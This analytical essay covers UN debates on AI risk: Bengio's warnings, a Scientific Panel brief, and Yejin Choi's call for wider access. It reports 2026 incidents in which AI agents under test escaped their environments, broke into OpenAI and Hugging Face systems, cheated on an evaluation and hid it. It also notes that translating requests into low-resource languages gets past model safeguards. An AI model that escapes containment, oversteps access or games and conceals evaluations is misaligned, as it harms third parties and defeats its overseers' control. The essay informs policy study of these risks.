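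Uuk and his five co-authors judged loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence points towards the danger but has serious flaws, not that the danger is improbable. Strategic deception had the broadest support, with seven assessments. The two available studies on whether AI systems can copy themselves and keep running without help had conflicting results. On balance, the evidence was slightly against situational awareness, which includes a model's knowledge of itself. No study scored high on whether its results would carry over to real use. Uuk and two of his co-authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, so they had no obvious motive to play the evidence down.

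Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got out of their test environments and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They also cheated on an evaluation and tried to conceal it. No human directed the individual steps. In *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, Stanciuc (2026) writes that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. Stanciuc adds that Anthropic has reported four cases in which its own models reached third parties' systems during similar tests.

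The Scientific Panel made the incident the subject of its first thematic brief, released on 21 September 2026. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026 Incident* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), Bengio says that three conditions researchers had long warned about had now come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. The Panel's immediate lesson is that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It worries more about how companies now train agents, because that training can give agents goals of their own and lead them to break safety rules deliberately and cover it up. The Panel warns against being reassured that people stopped these agents, because more capable agents may understand the safeguards and plan around them.

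The Panel does not predict a severe loss of control. It states on its web page for the brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, that it has not estimated the probability or timing of one. It also says that this uncertainty is not evidence that the systems will stay controllable. It reviews options from fields such as aviation and nuclear power but does not recommend any.

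Bengio co-chairs the Panel and speaks for it in the press release, so the brief does not independently confirm his view. The evidence is more independent of him, since the Panel drew on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face and on an investigation by METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had little to gain from admitting that its agents had broken into another company.

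Some critics accept these facts but reject the Panel's interpretation. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the system did what its makers built it to do. They say an agent will take a harmful shortcut if it has a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weakly enforced rules. They also object to treating agents' generated text as a record of motives. They propose holding companies liable, which does not depend on contested claims about catastrophe.

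They are right that the people who built and tested the agents are responsible, and right to be wary of reading intentions into generated text. But the shortcut, as they explain it, is very close to what researchers mean by misalignment, because the agents pursued the goal they had been trained on in ways their developers did not intend. The break-in also happened, however one reads the text. Liability would give companies a reason to be careful, but after an irreversible loss of control there might be no one able to sue. The Panel also notes, in a passage that Tucker and colleagues quote, that some losses could be too large for a single firm to cover.

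The incident partly fills the gap that Uuk and colleagues found, since it affected a real company's systems. But it was far from what Bengio described in 2025, because people noticed the agents and stopped them.

### Bengio's return to the Council

On 23 September 2026, two days after the brief came out, Bengio addressed the Council again. France held the presidency and had convened the meeting, the Council's first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The other briefers were chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face.

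Bengio named the same three threats as in 2025, but much less cautiously. In his published text, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he calls the dangers "real and imminent", though he still describes the future as uncertain and debated. The incident supports calling them real, but "imminent" goes further than the Panel he co-chairs, which had declined to put a date on severe loss of control.

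His requests had become specific enough for a legislature to act on. He wanted developers to have to show independent experts that a system is safe before they train it and again before they deploy it, and to report all security incidents under a common definition. He also wanted governments to license frontier AI as they do medicines, aircraft and nuclear power, and to require developers to carry liability insurance, a position close to that of Tucker and colleagues. Companies had said they would slow down if they could, but that competition left them no choice. He rejected this claim and told the Council that "They can" slow down.

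The executives agreed with much of Bengio's diagnosis. Altman said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe, and Amodei proposed that states ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons and set up ways to verify what frontier systems can do, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Amodei's proposal would establish one of Bengio's red lines and some of the verification he wanted. But a company can benefit when people think its product is immensely powerful, which weakens the executives' agreement as evidence. Bengio acknowledged that many people suspect a marketing stunt, but said that independent experts had validated the reports of the agents' behaviour.

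The American position had barely changed. Kratsios told the Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI's development or to "constrain it with new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk*). Britain had moved closer to Bengio's position. Ed Miliband, the foreign secretary, said of the executives' warnings that "we cannot ignore them because they are right", and promised that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a single set of global safety standards.

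## Yejin Choi: smaller models, more languages and wider access

Choi, the last of the three briefers to speak, wanted many more people to be able to build frontier AI, whereas Bengio wanted governments to have more control over it. Her text, which Stanford published as *A Call for Expanding the AI Frontier for All* (Choi, 2025), does not address weapons, loss of control or catastrophic risk. Her case bears on safety only in narrower ways: whether a system works reliably for its users, whether it can tell when it doesn't know something, and whose values it reflects.

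### Her case against relying on scale

Scaling means improving AI by training larger models on more data with more computing power. Choi accepted that it had produced impressive results but objected that so much of the field's money and effort had gone into it, when only a handful of companies in a few countries can afford it. Researchers elsewhere cannot experiment at the frontier, so whatever they would have discovered is lost. Bengio had worried about the power this concentration gives the winners, and Choi thought it also made the research worse.

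One of the two directions Choi proposed was smaller systems that learn from far less data, adapt through interaction and recognise what they do not know. Children, she said, gain common sense by observing the world rather than by reading endless words. Their example shows that learning this way is possible, but not that anyone knows how to build a machine that does it. Choi presented this to the Council as a research question and named no system that had achieved it.

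The Scientific Panel reported a steep rise in FrontierMath scores, which suggests that scaling has not run out since Choi spoke. Scale alone may not explain the rise, because developers have changed their training methods as well as their budgets. Few people fund alternatives to scaling, so they can hardly be expected to keep up. Still, the argument based on wider access is now stronger than the argument that AI needs a new method to advance.

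A model's ability to recognise when it is uncertain is also separate from its size. Developers could reward large models for expressing uncertainty, as proposed in the OpenAI study that Bengio cited.

She also called for AI that serves many languages and cultures from the start. She said developers would have to rethink their training data, what they reward in training and how they evaluate the result, rather than patch gaps afterwards. She admitted that nobody yet knows how to measure whether a system fits the values of different societies, or who should take part in deciding that. Choosing who takes part may be the harder problem, because people within a country disagree about values, and a government could present its censorship rules as national values and demand that a model follow them.

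Choi ended with three requests to governments and international bodies. She asked them to fund risky research that companies neglect because it may not turn a profit soon. She also asked them to build shared infrastructure: open datasets in many languages, tests of cultural range and practical use, and computing power for universities and countries that have little. Her third request was to train people through fellowships, exchanges and lasting joint institutes.

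### How models do in other languages

Her claim about languages holds up. The Scientific Panel's second thematic brief, released in November 2026, found substantial performance gaps in many underrepresented languages, according to a summary by the UN's innovation network (UNIN, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*). Boechat's *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (2026) reports that models do considerably worse in many African languages than in English or French. One likely cause is that training text covers only a fraction of the world's more than 7,000 languages (Global Issues, *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference*, 2026).

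People who use these languages may also pay more. The UN Development Programme's *Building Safer AI for All Languages* puts the cost at up to five times that of equivalent use in English. Part of the reason is probably that models split text into fragments called tokens, and companies usually charge by the token. A sentence in a language that was rare in the model's training data tends to split into more tokens. A clinic working in Lingala could therefore pay several times as much as one working in English and get worse answers.

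The more important finding for safety is that people can get around a model's protections more easily in some low-resource languages, which have little text to train on. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English might answer it in one of these languages. People who don't speak the language can try this with translation software.

The Panel recommends evaluation sets developed with native speakers, which is close to what Choi asked for. A test translated from English may keep questions about American schools or law, and it can miss mistakes that any native speaker would notice. Writing a good local test also costs far less than training a model. A health ministry that couldn't build its own system could use such a test before buying one.

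### Open-weight models and who can build

The evidence also supports Choi on concentration. According to the Scientific Panel's figures, the United States and China have far more computing power than any other country. But open-weight models complicate her conclusion. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and adapt the model.

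In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in early December 2026. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

A university in Dakar could download an open model, train it further on Wolof text and run it without paying a foreign company for each query. The Panel says that countries can adapt language models at modest cost with open models, rented computing power and carefully chosen local data, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). It adds that data offers the most value for reuse but currently attracts the least investment, which supports Choi's request for shared datasets.

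It does much less to widen who can build AI. The two models Raschka singled out come from the two countries that already dominate computing. The university in Dakar would inherit the original developer's choices about what to train on and what to reward, which are the foundations Choi wanted to rethink. It would also depend on the developer to keep publishing new versions. Adapting a model is a real contribution and may lead to some good research, but the university still could not try a different way of making a frontier model.

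A model small enough to fit on a phone can work without an internet connection once someone has installed it. About two billion people were still offline in 2026, Boechat reports. Open weights alone don't provide this advantage, because people without internet access usually can't use a model that needs a rack of specialised chips.

### The capacity gap and the proposed fund

Guterres's fourth priority overlapped heavily with Choi's requests. He asked for investment in training, public infrastructure, diverse data and fair access to AI tools and computing power. He also referred the Council to his report on how to pay for this, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (UN document A/79/966, 2025).

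In the report, Guterres sorts countries into five tiers. Tier 0 countries, labelled "AI nascent", have unreliable electricity and internet connections and little usable data. Tier 4 countries train their own large models. In 2024, 59% of UN members and 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy. Private investors seldom put money into the bottom tiers because the expected returns are too low for the risk.

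Guterres therefore proposed a Global Fund for AI, starting with $1 billion to $3 billion. Over two to four years, it would help a group of tier 0 countries reach tier 1, mainly by giving each a minimum of skills, computing power, data and models to reuse. Even if donors paid in full, most of these countries would end up three tiers below those that build frontier models. That may well be the best use of a small sum, but it is much less ambitious than Choi's goal of giving everyone everywhere a role in building AI.

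Contributions would be voluntary. One suggestion was that large technology platforms donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. To raise $1 billion, they would need $10 trillion of transactions at the lower rate or $2 trillion at the higher one. Guterres pointed to the charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion for Unitaid, a global health agency, since 2006. But a donation is less dependable than a charge because each platform can decline and leave its rivals to pay.

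Bigger schemes had already been proposed, including a $60 billion fund announced at an African summit in 2025, but Guterres noted that several had no clear source of money. He counted 48 vulnerable states outside Africa that the recent schemes might miss, even if the African fund covered the whole continent.

The Global Fund was still a proposal in November 2026, when Guterres raised it again at the Barbados summit (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026)). But the UN's tracker for such commitments (United Nations' *Objective 5.9*) lists the task as completed, because its only milestone was submitting the report.

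Guterres's report had also invited states to set up centres for AI cooperation and link them in a network. On 5 July 2026, centres from 19 countries and organisations launched such a network in Geneva, according to Fudan University's *联合国支持的人工智能能力发展网络正式成立，中国这一中心牵头筹备* (2026). They plan joint courses, wider use of open computing and data, and academic exchanges, which would meet part of Choi's second and third requests. The organisers had been preparing the network for almost two years, so it did not result from her briefing.

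### Access and dependence

Several African leaders also called for wider access, but they were more worried about dependence than about the direction of research. Somalia's president, Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, warned of "technological dependency syndrome", according to the United Nations transcript. He said outsiders often hold both the technology and the data of the communities it affects, creating a risk of "digital colonialism". He wanted partnerships with the African Union and support for African strategies that prioritize control of data, digital literacy and home-grown inventions.

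Algeria's foreign minister, Ahmed Attaf, said that Africa has 18% of the world's people but only 1% of the world's capacity to store and process data, and that its internet coverage is 38%, against a world average above 68%. According to the United Nations press summary, he also rejected Africa's "being transformed into a lab rat" for new technologies. Wider access can cause the harm he described if a company sells a poorly tested system to a country that can't inspect it. The Scientific Panel later warned that poorer countries may be unable to build, inspect or audit the systems they increasingly depend on, The Next Web (2026) reported. Many rich countries don't require inspection either. According to OECD figures that Boechat cites, only 39% of member countries require a risk assessment before government bodies deploy AI.

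Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Musa Timothy Kabba, said that Africa had suffered from every critical invention, and gave as examples the technology that helped others enslave Africans and the gunpowder that killed them. He wanted global rules to limit what a few countries and companies could do to everyone else. Wider access would not prevent this kind of harm, because more computing power in Sierra Leone would do little to protect it from the way others use theirs.

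At the Barbados summit, Mottley agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a foreign company's models in an emergency, and said it had to be a condition of the sale. This would give some control to a small state that can only buy models, not build them. But a company may not bother to negotiate with such a small customer, and a government would hesitate to switch off a system that its hospitals relied on.

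China's vice-minister Ma Zhaoxu urged the Council meeting to seek consensus on governing AI and to make its development more inclusive. At the launch of the Geneva network, the Chinese diplomat Shen Jian called for equal participation, shared benefits and more practical help for developing countries with training and applications (Xinhua's *China attends launch of global AI capacity development network* (2026)). A Chinese centre, at Fudan University in Shanghai, organised the network with institutions from Senegal, India and elsewhere, and led the planning of its temporary secretariat and detailed rules.

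China also has an interest in the outcome, because a country that adapts Chinese models with help from a Chinese centre will rely less on American companies and more on China. Mohamud's warning therefore applies to both suppliers. Open weights do reduce that dependence, since a developer can't withdraw a model that others have already downloaded.

### Wider access and wider misuse

Bengio had just told the Council that AI could help malicious people make weapons and attack computer networks. Choi wanted many more people to have capable AI and did not discuss how some of them might misuse it.

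Countries can get much of the benefit of AI without its most dangerous abilities. In its November brief, the Panel recommends narrow systems built for one task, or open models adapted to local needs, alongside effective guardrails on frontier models before and during use. A narrow system that recognises cassava disease in photographs, for example, would not help a terrorist. Most of what Choi requested, such as datasets, tests and fellowships, also carries little risk. Better work on languages would help close a gap in safeguards that attackers can already exploit.

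General-purpose open models are a harder case, because users can strip out the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) that such models take six to seven months to catch up with closed ones on cybersecurity. If that gap holds, defenders have about half a year to fix the weaknesses a new closed model can find. After that, attackers will have a similar tool without restrictions.

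If Choi's research succeeded, it would make the problem harder still. A method that produced the same abilities from far less data and computing power would help a university in Freetown, but it would also help people who had no large data centre for inspectors to find. Choi wanted public bodies to fund this research, and they could require grant recipients to test a model for dangerous abilities before publishing its weights.
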